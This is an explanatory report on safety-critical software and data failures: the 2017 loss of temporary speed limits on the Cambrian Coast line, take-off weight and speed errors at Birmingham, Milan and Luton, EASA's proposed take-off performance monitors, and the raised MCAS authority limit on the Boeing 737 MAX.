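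Some values don't exist when the regulator approves the software. An engine controller may need calibration data for its own pressure sensor, and there can be thousands of possible files, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) explains. In such cases, the regulator approves the structure of the file and reviews the plans for filling and checking it. The manufacturer verifies the values in production. Flight control software usually checks that such data falls within a valid range, but the Forum warns that a wrong value inside the range can still be unsafe.

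## The Cambrian line in 2017: speed limits lost while the screen showed them in force

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without the temporary speed limits that should have slowed them near level crossings. Nobody was hurt. Signallers had entered the limits correctly, and a screen in the control room showed them in force, but the computer that sent speed limits to the trains had lost these in a restart the night before.

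*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the failure to a single piece of software. That software sent the speed limits to the signalling computer and also supplied the screen that signallers used to check that the limits had arrived.

### How a temporary limit reached a train

Signallers at Machynlleth control the Cambrian lines, which run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli. In 2011 Network Rail, which owns the track, began using a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) on these lines. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train limits on how far it may go and how fast by radio, so the system needs no lineside signals. The driver sees the permitted speed on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces it.

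In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed limits, which Network Rail had imposed between 2014 and 2016 to give people at level crossings enough warning of an approaching train. To set a limit, a signaller typed its position and speed into a terminal of a system called GEST. The GEST server passed the limit to the radio block centre and kept its own copy in a database. The radio block centre sent back the limits it held, and the server compared them with the signallers' entries. Flags on the terminal's track diagram were green if the two agreed and red if they did not.

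The radio block centre stored permanent speed limits in non-volatile memory and temporary ones in volatile memory, so a restart erased only the temporary limits. It restarted itself as a precaution ten to twelve times a year, when trains' requests conflicted or another exceptional event occurred. After each restart, which staff called a rollover, the GEST server had to send the temporary limits again. A signaller then compared the limits on the GEST screen with a printed list kept beside it. If they matched, the signaller clicked a button to unlock the radio block centre and let trains run.

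### One thread with two jobs

The GEST server's program consisted of several threads, or parts that run side by side. One thread exchanged messages with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. A third, the Operation thread, moved data between the two. It supplied the limits for the radio block centre, compared the centre's reports with the signallers' entries, and sent the result for display.

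At some point the Operation thread stopped, while the other two kept running. Those two sent messages over their links every half second, and a "watchdog" function would have raised an alarm if either link had failed. No watchdog covered the Operation thread. It sent data to the terminal only when something had changed, so a stopped thread looked the same as one with no changes to send. The terminal kept displaying the last data it had received.

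Those data were correct at first, because the radio block centre still held the limits. If a signaller had tried to add or remove one, the terminal would have displayed an error message, but nobody needed to. Logs show that the limits loaded properly after the previous rollover, on 27 September, so the thread may not have been running for up to three weeks.

Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train at Machynlleth requested a stretch of track that the radio block centre had already given to another train, which triggered a rollover. The centre lost its temporary speed limits, received no new copy, and restarted as if there were none. The terminal still showed all the limits with green flags. The server should have kept the unlock button inactive until the limits in the radio block centre matched the signallers' entries, but the button became active anyway. Normal working resumed at about 23:19.

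There were small signs of trouble. After a normal rollover, the flags turn red, disappear, and come back green one at a time, but with the thread stopped, they all come back together, already green. In laboratory tests, the failing thread also produced an "unknown exception" message, but at Machynlleth this would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Signallers were not required to watch the flags return, and their training did not cover the message.

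### The driver's report

Three trains used the line on the morning of 20 October before anyone reported a problem. The fourth, the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, went through a 30 km/h limit between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h. At that speed, anyone using the crossing would have had less than half the intended warning. The train's driver then reported that the cab display was wrong.

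Drivers must read weekly notices that list temporary limits, and report any that the cab display does not show. The notices recorded the intended limits independently of the GEST screen, and the cab display showed the limits the train was receiving. Comparing the two was therefore a better test than the one in the control room, but the designers had not relied on it. RAIB warns that staff trust the ERTMS display so much that it may override what they remember from the notices. The missing limits were also easy to overlook in places. RAIB's interim report *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018) notes that at many of the seven sites trains were already travelling slowly because of a nearby station or a permanent limit.

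A technician found that no temporary limits were reaching any train. Resetting the radio block centre and the GEST server did not help. Staff ran trains on verbal and written instructions and called the supplier, Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi. On the advice of the supplier's engineer, the technician deleted the GEST database and staff re-entered the limits. A test train then ran at reduced speed while its driver confirmed that each limit appeared in the cab. Normal service resumed at 15:50.

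Deleting the database destroyed evidence, and staff also let the server's event log be overwritten because nobody had told them what to keep. RAIB therefore describes the cause of the thread's failure only as probable. The server stored each limit in two formats, one for the terminal and one for the radio block centre, and matched them by an identity code. Laboratory tests showed that if a code was corrupted, a server starting up would find no match and its Operation thread would stop. The standby server, like the one at Swanwick, ran the same software as the main server. It copied the main server's database every five seconds, so it would have copied the corrupted code too.

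Ansaldo ran these tests, including extra ones that RAIB requested, on a replica in France, so the investigators depended on the supplier for much of their evidence. Events on the day support the result. One server displayed "unknown exception" when the technician restarted it with a copy of the suspect database, and the other server recovered once its database was empty. The design was unsafe regardless of what stopped the thread.

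### Safety integrity levels and the signaller's check

A safety integrity level (SIL) states how dependable a safety function must be, from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest). The European specification for ERTMS required SIL 4 for enforcing speed limits, with no exception for temporary ones. It associates SIL 4 with less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail at random, but they have no accepted way to calculate how often design errors in software will cause failures. For these errors, the SIL determines how rigorously a company must specify, write, check and test the product. A SIL 4 label on software therefore describes the development process, not a measured failure rate.

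Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, examined whether SIL 4 railway equipment performs as well as its label implies. Published figures gave about 710 million hours of operation with no accident caused by a signalling failure. Short cautiously assumed one accident, and 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident because most do no harm. This gave one unsafe failure every one to ten million hours, which is only the SIL 2 range. Much equipment was missing from the count, and adding guesses for some of it brought the estimate to the edge of SIL 4. The data are too limited to show whether the equipment meets the SIL 4 target.

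On the Cambrian lines, the radio block centre met SIL 4, but GEST was designed only to SIL 2. This did not matter for permanent limits, which engineers had validated during commissioning and which stayed in the radio block centre, but temporary limits had to come from GEST after every rollover. Ansaldo's designers therefore had the signaller compare the screen with the printed list, intending GEST and this check together to meet the SIL 4 requirement. A wrong limit would then reach trains only if GEST sent it and the signaller missed it.

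This reasoning works only if the same fault cannot cause both errors. The signaller and the printed list of intended values were independent of the software. But the screen, which was supposed to show the loaded values, depended on the thread that had failed to load them. Signallers were comparing the list with an old copy of itself, so greater care would not have helped. The active unlock button, which seemed to confirm the result, came from the same faulty server. The check could still catch other mistakes, such as a mistyped speed.

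RAIB found that Ansaldo could have prevented the incident by sending the radio block centre's reports to the screen by a separate route, or by adding a monitor for the Operation thread. Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements specified separate routes. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements for programmers in Spain, who probably did not know that the safety case relied on an independent display.

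The hazard log, a record of dangers and the measures against them, required the displayed limits always to match those in the radio block centre. The test meant to confirm this did not include a software failure, and Ansaldo could not produce any analysis of what would happen if one thread stopped. The software was also required to refresh the display periodically, but the Operation thread sent only changes. If the terminal had been designed to receive regular updates and raise an alarm when they stopped, signallers would probably have noticed the fault before the rollover.

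### What the assessor and the client reviewed

The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011) defines an independent safety assessor as someone outside the design, development and operating teams who judges whether a system's safety requirements suit its planned use (validation) and whether the system meets them (verification). The research organisation SINTEF notes that safety-critical railway work must have such an assessor. The Cambrian project's assessor was Lloyd's Register Rail, now part of Ricardo.

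The safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, drew heavily on a French project. Ansaldo was adapting GEST for a new high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg, and the Cambrian documents mainly analysed how the Welsh version differed. The documents stated that the French product met its safety requirements at SIL 2 but did not mention that its design was unfinished.

Lloyd's Register Rail had seen no independent assessment of the French version of GEST, and it raised this as a category 1 observation, its most serious kind. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no safety case of its own because the French railway, SNCF, had not asked for one. Instead, it sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French signalling system. The review listed five issues concerning GEST, all closed. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted the review as an independent assessment and closed its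 observation.

But SNCF had reviewed a design that later changed. On the French line, maintenance staff at a separate site used the GEST terminal. With volatile memory, signallers would have had to ask them to check the limits and unlock the radio block centre after every rollover. To avoid this, Ansaldo moved the French temporary limits into non-volatile memory, which incidentally removed the hazard. It could have done the same in Wales, even after the system was in service, but considered the change unnecessary because signallers there checked the screen.

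Lloyd's Register Rail could have asked for more evidence, or left the observation open so that Network Rail's review panel would see it. RAIB thinks the panel might then have asked for more assurance. RAIB also thinks a separate safety case for GEST would probably have exposed the weakness. Hitachi disputes that one was possible, because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. With or without a separate safety case, someone needed to state how dependable the reloading of limits had to be, and RAIB found no such statement in the papers Ansaldo supplied.

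Network Rail countersigned the GEST safety report and accepted the safety case. As the client, it was responsible under the European standards for helping to develop the requirements, but it had little experience of ERTMS. It set up expert review groups and hired contractors who had worked on similar projects. However, the written remits of the review groups and the assessor did not include a critical examination of the GEST requirements. As with Milstar's load tape, none of the several organisations that reviewed the work had the task of checking its most important part.

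### The fixes and the regulator's letters

Soon after the incident, Network Rail told staff to enter all temporary limits by hand after a rollover and confirm them with a test train. It later replaced this procedure with a second, manual reset, after which staff verified the limits using a data logger connected to the system's internal communication lines. Maintenance staff also checked daily that trains were receiving the limits. These checks examined the data being sent, which the signallers' screen had not reliably shown.

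RAIB made five recommendations. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, reported on them in a series of letters with the same title as RAIB's report, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (the first is Stewart, 2020). By March 2024, ORR had closed all five or recorded them as implemented.

| Recommendation | For | ORR's decision | Date of letter |
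|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A safety procedure for clients buying critical software | Network Rail | Closed | March 2023 |
| 2. A review of the supplier's safety processes | Hitachi | Implemented | December 2020 |
| 3. Better learning from software failures | Network Rail | Closed | March 2024 |
| 4. Keeping data needed for investigations | Network Rail and Hitachi | Implemented | May 2021 |
| 5. A technical fix that meets SIL 4 | Hitachi | Closed | March 2024 |

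The technical fix stores temporary limits in non-volatile memory in the radio block centre, as on the French line. Hitachi first proposed to deliver it by December 2020, and it has been in use since May 2022. According to Stewart (2024), tests showed that it eliminates the 2017 failure. The wider claim that the system meets SIL 4 still depends mainly on compliance with development standards, since testing cannot cover everything the software might do. A body called NCB assessed that compliance, so confidence in the new system again depends on how thorough that assessment was.

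For the first recommendation, the industry body RSSB published a new standard in September 2022. Stewart (2023) says it brings together practices that projects should already have been following. Network Rail's licence requires the company to follow the standard or an equivalent. RSSB's *New standard helps software reliability, improves safety, and saves £8.2m* credits the standard with a significant reduction in incidents involving software, but gives no incident figures.

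The evidence on the other three recommendations is weaker. When ORR asked Hitachi how it used safety analysis to prevent future errors, the company referred to its general procedures and standards, and ORR accepted the answer. Stewart (2021) reports that the data recommendation led to a written instruction telling staff what to save before they restart a failed system. In response to the third, RSSB created a library of case studies, mostly from other industries. RAIB had also asked Network Rail to finish classifying ERTMS failures, after finding that the industry's reporting template for them was still blank. ORR did not mention that work in its stated reasons for closing the recommendation.

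## Take-off weights and speeds in airline operations

An airline crew calculates new safety limits for every take-off, often less than half an hour beforehand. The wrong limit at Swanwick did no harm for twelve years, but a wrong take-off speed is used the same day, so the crew has only minutes to find the error.

### From weight to thrust and speeds

The lift from an aeroplane's wings grows with the square of its speed. A heavier aeroplane therefore has to go faster to leave the ground, and with the same thrust it takes longer to reach that speed. Ignoring friction and air resistance:

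take-off run = v² / 2a, which is proportional to weight² / thrust

Here v is the speed at lift-off and a is the acceleration. An extra 10 percent of weight lengthens the run by about 21 percent.

Crews use three take-off speeds. V1 is the decision speed. Below it the crew can still stop on the runway, and above it they should continue even if an engine fails. The pilot raises the nose at VR, the rotation speed. V2 is the speed for a safe climb after an engine failure.

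The crew also chooses the thrust. Most take-offs use less than full thrust, which keeps the engines cooler and makes them last longer. Engines produce less thrust in hot air, so pilots can reduce thrust by entering an "assumed temperature" higher than the real one, which limits the engines to the thrust they could produce at that temperature. Performance software calculates the largest reduction that still lets the aeroplane either stop on the runway from V1 or continue and clear any obstacles after an engine failure. A heavy load, a short runway or hot weather makes the allowed reduction smaller. Reducing thrust uses up spare runway, so an error in the weight is more dangerous than it would be at full thrust.

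The take-off weight comes from the load sheet, which the airline issues shortly before departure. The load sheet gives the zero fuel weight, which is the weight of the aeroplane with its passengers and cargo but no fuel. Adding the fuel gives the gross weight, and subtracting the fuel for starting and taxiing gives the take-off weight.

Crews check these figures in several ways, although procedures vary between airlines. They compare the load sheet with the estimate in the flight plan. Each pilot calculates the thrust and speeds on a separate tablet, and the two compare results. One pilot then types the results into the flight management computer, and the other verifies the entry. On the Boeing 777, this computer also calculates its own speeds from the zero fuel weight and the fuel on board. Italy's air safety investigator, ANSV, describes these procedures in *Accident Boeing B777-300ER,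 registration marks PT-MUG* (2026). Comparing results from two tablets can catch typing slips, but not an incorrect weight that both pilots have entered.

### Birmingham, July 2020: women counted as children

On 21 July 2020 a Boeing 737 of the airline TUI left Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca weighing 1,244 kg more than its load sheet showed. *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traced the error to an upgraded reservation system. The airline used standard weights of 69 kg for a woman and 35 kg for a child. As at Swanwick, the stored numbers were correct but the software used the wrong one. It gave 38 women with the title "Miss" the weight of a child, because in the country where programmers had written the upgrade, "Miss" meant a child and "Ms" an adult.

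Staff had discussed passengers' titles in training meetings that February, but not how a title affected the assumed weight. None of the acceptance tests covered titles.

The airline had known about the fault for eleven days. On 10 July, on the first flight after the upgrade, a flight dispatcher and a systems manager noticed a woman listed as a child, and a check found two more. Nobody filed a safety report, but staff began going through the next day's bookings every afternoon and evening to change "Miss" to "Ms" for adults. On Friday 17 July, the programmers automated the change, but only for passengers who had not yet checked in.

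The staff who corrected bookings did not work that weekend. Online check-in for the Tuesday flight opened early on Monday, before anyone had corrected the titles. A programmer was also modifying the automatic fix that day, which may have stopped it from working. Three TUI flights left the UK on Tuesday with wrong load sheets.

The Birmingham crew noticed that the load sheet gave a take-off weight of 64,889 kg, 1,606 kg less than the flight plan, and listed 65 children instead of the 29 on the flight plan. The commander thought the number of children was high but plausible, because passengers had often changed their trips at short notice before the airline suspended flights during the pandemic. The crew accepted the load sheet. Adding the missing 1,244 kg gives a true weight of 66,133 kg, only 362 kg less than the flight plan. The pilots then calculated the take-off performance independently,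 but both used the incorrect weight from the load sheet.

The error had little effect. The speeds should have been one knot higher, and the engines' fan speed, a measure of thrust, should have been 88.9 percent instead of 88.3. The crew had allowed for a five-knot tailwind although the air was calm. Without that allowance, take-off at the true weight required only 88.2 percent. The tailwind allowance was a general precaution, and it covered an error that nobody had identified, as the extra 55 psi did in the reactor example.

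A Qantas crew had similar protection at Canberra in December 2024 because they had chosen to use the full runway and had taken no credit for a headwind. The load sheet left out 51 passengers and 4,291 kg, which made the take-off speeds three to four knots too low, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loadsheet error not communicated prior to 737 take-off* (2025). Ground staff found the error before departure but could not reach the pilots, who did not answer a phone call and had switched off one radio to avoid distraction. A gate agent then assumed that the cabin manager had overheard the message and would pass it on.

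### Milan, July 2024: one spoken figure in two tablets

The LATAM flight that left Milan Malpensa for São Paulo on 9 July 2024 had a correct load sheet. The Boeing 777 carried 398 people and had three pilots: a training captain, a captain learning the aircraft, and a relief captain. The pilots entered the correct zero fuel weight, 219.5 tonnes, into the flight computer, which added the fuel and displayed a gross weight of about 328.9 tonnes.

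The pilots needed to enter the take-off weight into their tablets. According to a summary of ANSV's analysis by FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, the training captain subtracted the taxi fuel from the gross weight in his head and got 228.8 tonnes instead of 328.4. He said the figure aloud and both pilots entered it. Their results matched, so the cross-check appeared to succeed. LATAM's manual required individual calculations, and each pilot made one, but both used the training captain's figure for the weight.

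The wrong weight gave a V1 of 145 knots and a VR of 149, when the correct speeds were about 172 and 181. The square-root rule gives a similar VR of about 179 knots (149 × √(328.4 / 228.8)). The tablets also produced an assumed temperature of 56°C when the actual temperature was 30°C, so the engines delivered too little thrust.

Two simple comparisons would have exposed the error. The training captain had read out a zero fuel weight of 219.5 tonnes less than a minute before, and a take-off weight of 228.8 tonnes would have left only about nine tonnes of fuel for a flight to Brazil. The flight computer also showed a gross weight 100 tonnes above the figure in the tablets. LATAM told ANSV that its pilots compare those two weights, but the investigators did not find this check in the manuals they consulted.

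The training captain dictated the tablets' results, and the trainee typed them into the flight computer. The computer displayed the message "V-SPEEDS UNAVAILABLE" because it had the correct weight and could not find a valid take-off with so little thrust. The training captain said he did not understand why the message was there. The relief captain suggested checking whether the display of reference speeds was switched on, which it was. About half a minute after first mentioning the message, the training captain said to proceed.

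The computer would normally have marked speeds below its own calculated minimum. This time it had not calculated any speeds, so it could not mark 145 and 149 as too low.

LATAM's flight manual was little help in interpreting the message. One entry said the message could appear with high thrust and low weight, or with low thrust and high weight, and that the crew should adjust thrust or weight to obtain take-off speeds. Another section prohibited take-off while the message was present, but attributed it to light aeroplanes using full thrust and gave reducing thrust as the preferred remedy. This aeroplane was heavy and already had too little thrust, so reducing it would have made matters worse. During the investigation, Boeing explained that incorrect data could also trigger the message, which neither passage mentioned.

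The pilot began to raise the nose at 150 knots, about 30 knots too slow. Six seconds later the tail touched the runway and left a groove 723 metres long. The relief captain called for full thrust twelve seconds after the pilot began to raise the nose. The aeroplane left the ground at 179 knots and passed the end of the runway at 155 feet. The crew dumped 72 tonnes of fuel and landed safely. Nobody was hurt, but the aeroplane was out of service until February 2025.

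In August 2024 LATAM prohibited pilots from asking each other for the data they use in these calculations and required each pilot to take it directly from the official document. The airline also introduced a third tablet on its 777s so that the third pilot can check the results. Both changes make it less likely that another mental slip will affect every calculation. They would not have caught TUI's error, because the official document was wrong in that case.

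### Luton, April 2025: the right speeds for a longer runway

At Luton on 22 April 2025, a Boeing 737 crew bound for Athens used thrust and speeds that suited a longer stretch of runway than the one they had. They had prepared to use the full length of Runway 25 but then accepted a departure from an intersection part of the way along it. The AAIB compares the two in *Boeing 737-8, G-CRUX* (2026):

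| Starting point | Runway available for the take-off run | Required thrust (fan speed) |
|---|---|---|
| Full length | 2,116 m | 81.4% |
| Intersection A | 1,771 m | 85.2% |

The pilots remembered consulting the performance tool as they approached the runway and believed they had updated the speeds in the flight computer. Recorded data showed that V2 had not changed since they first entered it and that thrust never exceeded 82.1 percent. The aeroplane left the ground 162 metres before the end of the paved surface and crossed the end at a height of 13 feet. If it had lost thrust during the take-off run, it might have been unable to stop on the runway or clear obstacles.

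The original values were correct, but they became obsolete when the crew changed the starting point for the take-off, much as a reactor setpoint does when a plant extends the time between calibrations.

Another crew made a related error at Luton on 13 June 2025. The pilots of an Airbus A320 had calculated that they needed the full length of the runway, then told controllers out of habit that they could take off from the intersection. Their airline required a final comparison of the planned and actual starting points, but the AAIB explains in *Airbus A320-214, G-EZUK* (2026) that the pilots did this from memory. The commander believed he had given the intersection as both points. Neither pilot noticed anything wrong during the take-off. The airline's flight data monitoring, which analyses recordings after each flight, flagged the take-off later that day because the aeroplane had been low over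 the end of the runway.

### What a take-off monitor would compare

In 2025 EASA proposed to require a take-off performance monitoring system on many new aeroplanes. This is a runtime monitor, a separate function that watches a system in use and reports when it leaves its limits. EASA's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025) reviews 118 accidents and incidents from 1998 to 2023, in which 283 people died. For each one, EASA judged which of three checks could have prevented it:

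| Check | What it compares | Events it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Data, before take-off | Entered weights, speeds, thrust and flap settings with each other, and the distance needed with the runway available | 35 (30%) |
| Position, at the start of the run | Actual position and heading with the planned runway and the distance left | 61 (52%) |
| Performance, during the run | Actual acceleration, speed or distance with the expected figure | 50 (42%) |
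| At least one of the three | | 105 (89%) |

In 12 events, only the performance check would have worked. Another eight needed a system that weighs the aeroplane through sensors in its landing gear. EASA did not propose requiring one. Airlines that tried early versions found them unreliable and hard to calibrate, although the technology seems to have improved.

The 89 percent is probably too high. It depends on the crew understanding the alert and acting on it, which the LATAM crew did not do when their computer displayed a relevant message. The sample also leaves out events that nobody noticed or investigated.

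EASA's *Proposed amendment to CS-25* (2025) contains the draft rule for new designs. The system should warn the crew as early as possible, ideally while they are still preparing the cockpit. During the take-off run, an alert must come far enough below V1 for the aircraft to stop safely. Airbus already offers a system of this kind, fitted to all A350s and A380s. It starts comparing actual with expected acceleration at 30 knots and gives a red warning if the two differ by more than 15 percent at 90 knots.

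Applied to the three flights, the checks would have had mixed results:

- **Birmingham.** The missing weight was about 1.9 percent of the total, far too little for a 15 percent acceleration alert. A data check would also have been unlikely to find it, because the load sheet's weight was plausible and the speeds were consistent with it.
- **Milan.** The data check could have caught the conflict between the correct weight in the flight computer and the low speeds and thrust. The acceleration check might have missed it. If the system had calculated the expected acceleration from the correct weight and the selected thrust, the aeroplane would have accelerated as expected.
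- **Luton, April.** The thrust was close to the value planned for the full length, so the acceleration would have looked normal. The position check could have found that too little runway remained, depending on how much distance it required.

All large aeroplanes of new design would need the data and position checks. The performance check would be compulsory only for aeroplanes of at least 35 tonnes that carry cargo or have more than 19 passenger seats, which would exempt most business jets and regional turboprops. EASA found no event involving the exempt types that only this check would have prevented. Newly built airliners of existing designs would have to meet the same requirements starting six years after the law takes effect. Airlines would not have to modify aeroplanes already in service, so the system would cover only about 92 percent of the fleet even after 25 years.

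Using manufacturers' figures, EASA estimated that developing and certifying the system would cost a company €8 million for its first airliner type and €4 million for each later one. It assumed that the performance check accounts for half of this cost. Over ten years, the total would be about €16 million for new designs and €88 million for existing ones. EASA did not estimate what airlines would spend on training and revised procedures, but considered it small. An accident can cost tens of millions of euros, so preventing a few would cover the development cost.

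### The objection about false alarms

A monitor that often gives warnings during safe take-offs could teach pilots to ignore it, or prompt them to brake hard needlessly at high speed. A joint group of the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, is writing the technical standard for these systems. The group distinguishes a false alert, which comes from a malfunction, from a nuisance alert, which comes from the calculation while the equipment is working properly.

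RTCA's *Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Strategy Meeting Minutes* (2025) records figures on nuisance alerts that Airbus presented in October 2025. Typical weight errors in A350 operations make the take-off distance vary by roughly 10 percent either way. In about 30 percent of operations, runway length limits the take-off, leaving no spare distance in the calculation. If the monitor used the distance needed after an engine failure and allowed no margin, about half of those take-offs, or about 15 percent of all operations, could trigger a nuisance alert.

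The figure of one half probably reflects chance. If the required distance exactly equals the runway length and errors are as likely to lengthen it as to shorten it, about half of these take-offs will appear to need more runway than is available.

The 15 percent figure is therefore a forecast for one strict design, not a measurement of systems in service. Airbus itself pointed out at the meeting that EASA's draft did not require the monitor to compare predicted distances during the run, and allowed it to compare expected with actual performance. Airbus's own threshold, an acceleration 15 percent below the expected value, leaves room for ordinary variation because a shortfall that large lengthens the run to a given speed by about 18 percent, well outside the 10 percent spread.

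EASA had already relaxed its position. According to RTCA's April 2025 minutes, it accepted that predicting engine-failure distances in real time might be too difficult. It wanted those distances included in the checks before take-off, and said that a comparison with the available runway would be an acceptable minimum during the take-off run. But its draft for comment still says that any reference distance should account for an engine failure at V1. Airbus warned that current technology might not meet the draft. EASA replied that Airbus would have to supply more evidence and that other manufacturers would probably need to agree.

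A looser threshold can also miss dangerous take-offs. Airbus's existing position check compares the available runway with the estimated distance to lift-off, which normally assumes that all engines are working. The 737 at Luton lifted off 162 metres before the end of the runway, so a check with little added margin might not have triggered an alert. A check that assumed an engine failure would have been more likely to detect the danger, but it would also produce nuisance alerts on ordinary flights.

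The group has considered several ways to set the threshold. A Boeing representative argued in April 2025 that the system should give no alert if the take-off is safe, even when performance differs from the plan. The representative of the pilots' union ALPA wanted to know about large differences from the plan, though a milder caution would be enough. In August, according to RTCA's minutes, the group discussed an accuracy test for the check during the take-off run. The predicted distance would have to lie between the calculated distance with all engines working and 1.15 times that distance.

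ALPA suggested in October that the probability of avoiding a nuisance alert should be at least 90 percent. If that means 90 percent of take-offs, it would rule out the 15 percent design but still allow an unnecessary alert on one take-off in ten. A probability of seven in a million for high-speed aborted take-offs also came up in the same discussion, so the group was far from agreeing on a figure.

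RTCA's *Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Strategy* (2026) reports alert rates from A320s in service, which Airbus gave the group in January 2026. The most common alert, for a disagreement in the take-off speeds, occurred 5,000 times per million take-offs, or once in 200. The alert for a runway that was too short occurred ten times per million. These rates suggest that data and position checks can work without constant interruption. They do not show how many alerts were justified, and they do not cover the acceleration check, which was still in development for the A320.

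### Where the rule stands

The proposal was not yet law in late 2026. EASA had planned to adopt the rule for new designs in mid-2026. It expected a law at the end of the year that would make the system compulsory on newly built aeroplanes from early 2033. In January 2026, the standards group noted that EASA had not responded to comments on the draft. According to a later update on the UK CAA's *AAIB Report Boeing 737-800, G-JZHL* web page, the technical standard is in peer review and should appear by the end of March 2027, in line with EASA's revised rules for new designs. An earlier group gave up on a standard in 2015, partly because the technology was not mature enough.

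The CAA had not decided by January 2026 whether to require the system in Britain. The FAA told the group in August 2025 that limits on new rulemaking might force it to rely on the European requirement for aeroplanes in production, but that it would strongly encourage airlines to use the system.

In the meantime, flight data monitoring can find some of these errors after the flight. In July 2026 the UK CAA published a safety notice on take-off performance, following a study of four years of data from one airline. The study found that the best point in the take-off run to measure acceleration is between 80 knots and the moment of peak acceleration. The CAA concluded that it could not specify a single value for all operators to use in their monitoring. It advised each airline to set and keep refining its own criteria, and to investigate take-offs whose acceleration is more than three standard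 deviations from the average.

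## The Boeing 737 MAX: a control limit raised after its safety assessment

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight control software acted on false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed their noses down. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two planes died. The software could move a control surface on the tail about four times as far as the safety assessment assumed, because Boeing had raised the limit during development without redoing the assessment.

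### What MCAS did and how its limit grew

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In one test turn, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance weaken, although the rules require a smooth response. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

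MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor reported a high angle of attack. Its authority limit was the furthest it could move the stabiliser in one activation. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the history of this limit. The first version acted only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, programme leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

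Boeing chose the larger figure because a stabiliser has less effect at low speed and must move further to give the same push. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and concluded that adding low-speed values did not require a new safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, records this reasoning. The reasoning is weak for a fault that persists, because an aircraft whose nose keeps dropping gains speed while the stabiliser is still far out of position.

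### Who still worked from the old limit

Revision C of Boeing's requirements for MCAS had only high-speed values. Boeing added low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The review team found that the safety assessment had stopped at Revision C, and found no documented safety analysis of any later version. Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, reached a similar conclusion in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). According to a passage quoted in the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), under the higher limit, MCAS moved the stabiliser much further than the original safety assessment specified.

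The US Department of Transportation (DOT) asked its internal watchdog for a factual history of the certification. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2020) published a timeline, and the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports what FAA staff told the inspectors. Together with the review team's findings, it shows how unevenly knowledge of the change had spread:

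| Document or group | Version of MCAS |
|---|---|
| Boeing's system safety assessment | Revision C, high speed only |
| Boeing's analysis of single and multiple failures | Revision C, high speed only |
| Certification plans | Did not describe the extension to low speed |
| FAA flight-test staff | Knew of the change |
| Key FAA certification engineers | Said they did not know of the change |
| FAA staff who approved the level of pilot training | Said they did not know of the change |
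| The certified aircraft | Revision E, high and low speed |

According to the House Committee, Boeing's leaders approved the redesign of MCAS at 8:00 on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 that morning, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official to ask for the removal of MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, so the decision was based on the old version. The Committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. In January 2021, in an agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

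The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* says that some of the final flight tests of the controls, in late 2016, also used the less powerful MCAS because Boeing was still updating it. Those tests had the same weakness as the Milstar simulations that ran on default constants. The FAA did not make its own detailed analysis of MCAS until January 2019, after the first crash. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that several FAA certification engineers said this was the first time they had seen the full picture.

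### Boeing's and the FAA's accounts

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House Committee that its staff had repeatedly identified the system to regulators by name and described it as new. It also said that it had told the FAA many times that MCAS had been extended to low speed, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version operate during certification flights.

The evidence partly supports this, since the FAA's flight-test staff did know about the change. But the formal documents did not convey it, and the review team concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from them what signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing also had a reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. In 2013 its employees noted that stressing the system's novelty might lead to more certification work and pilot training, and they agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the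 existing speed trim system, which was technically correct. According to Insurance Journal (2020), MCAS took up two lines in the 482 slides of Boeing's early briefings.

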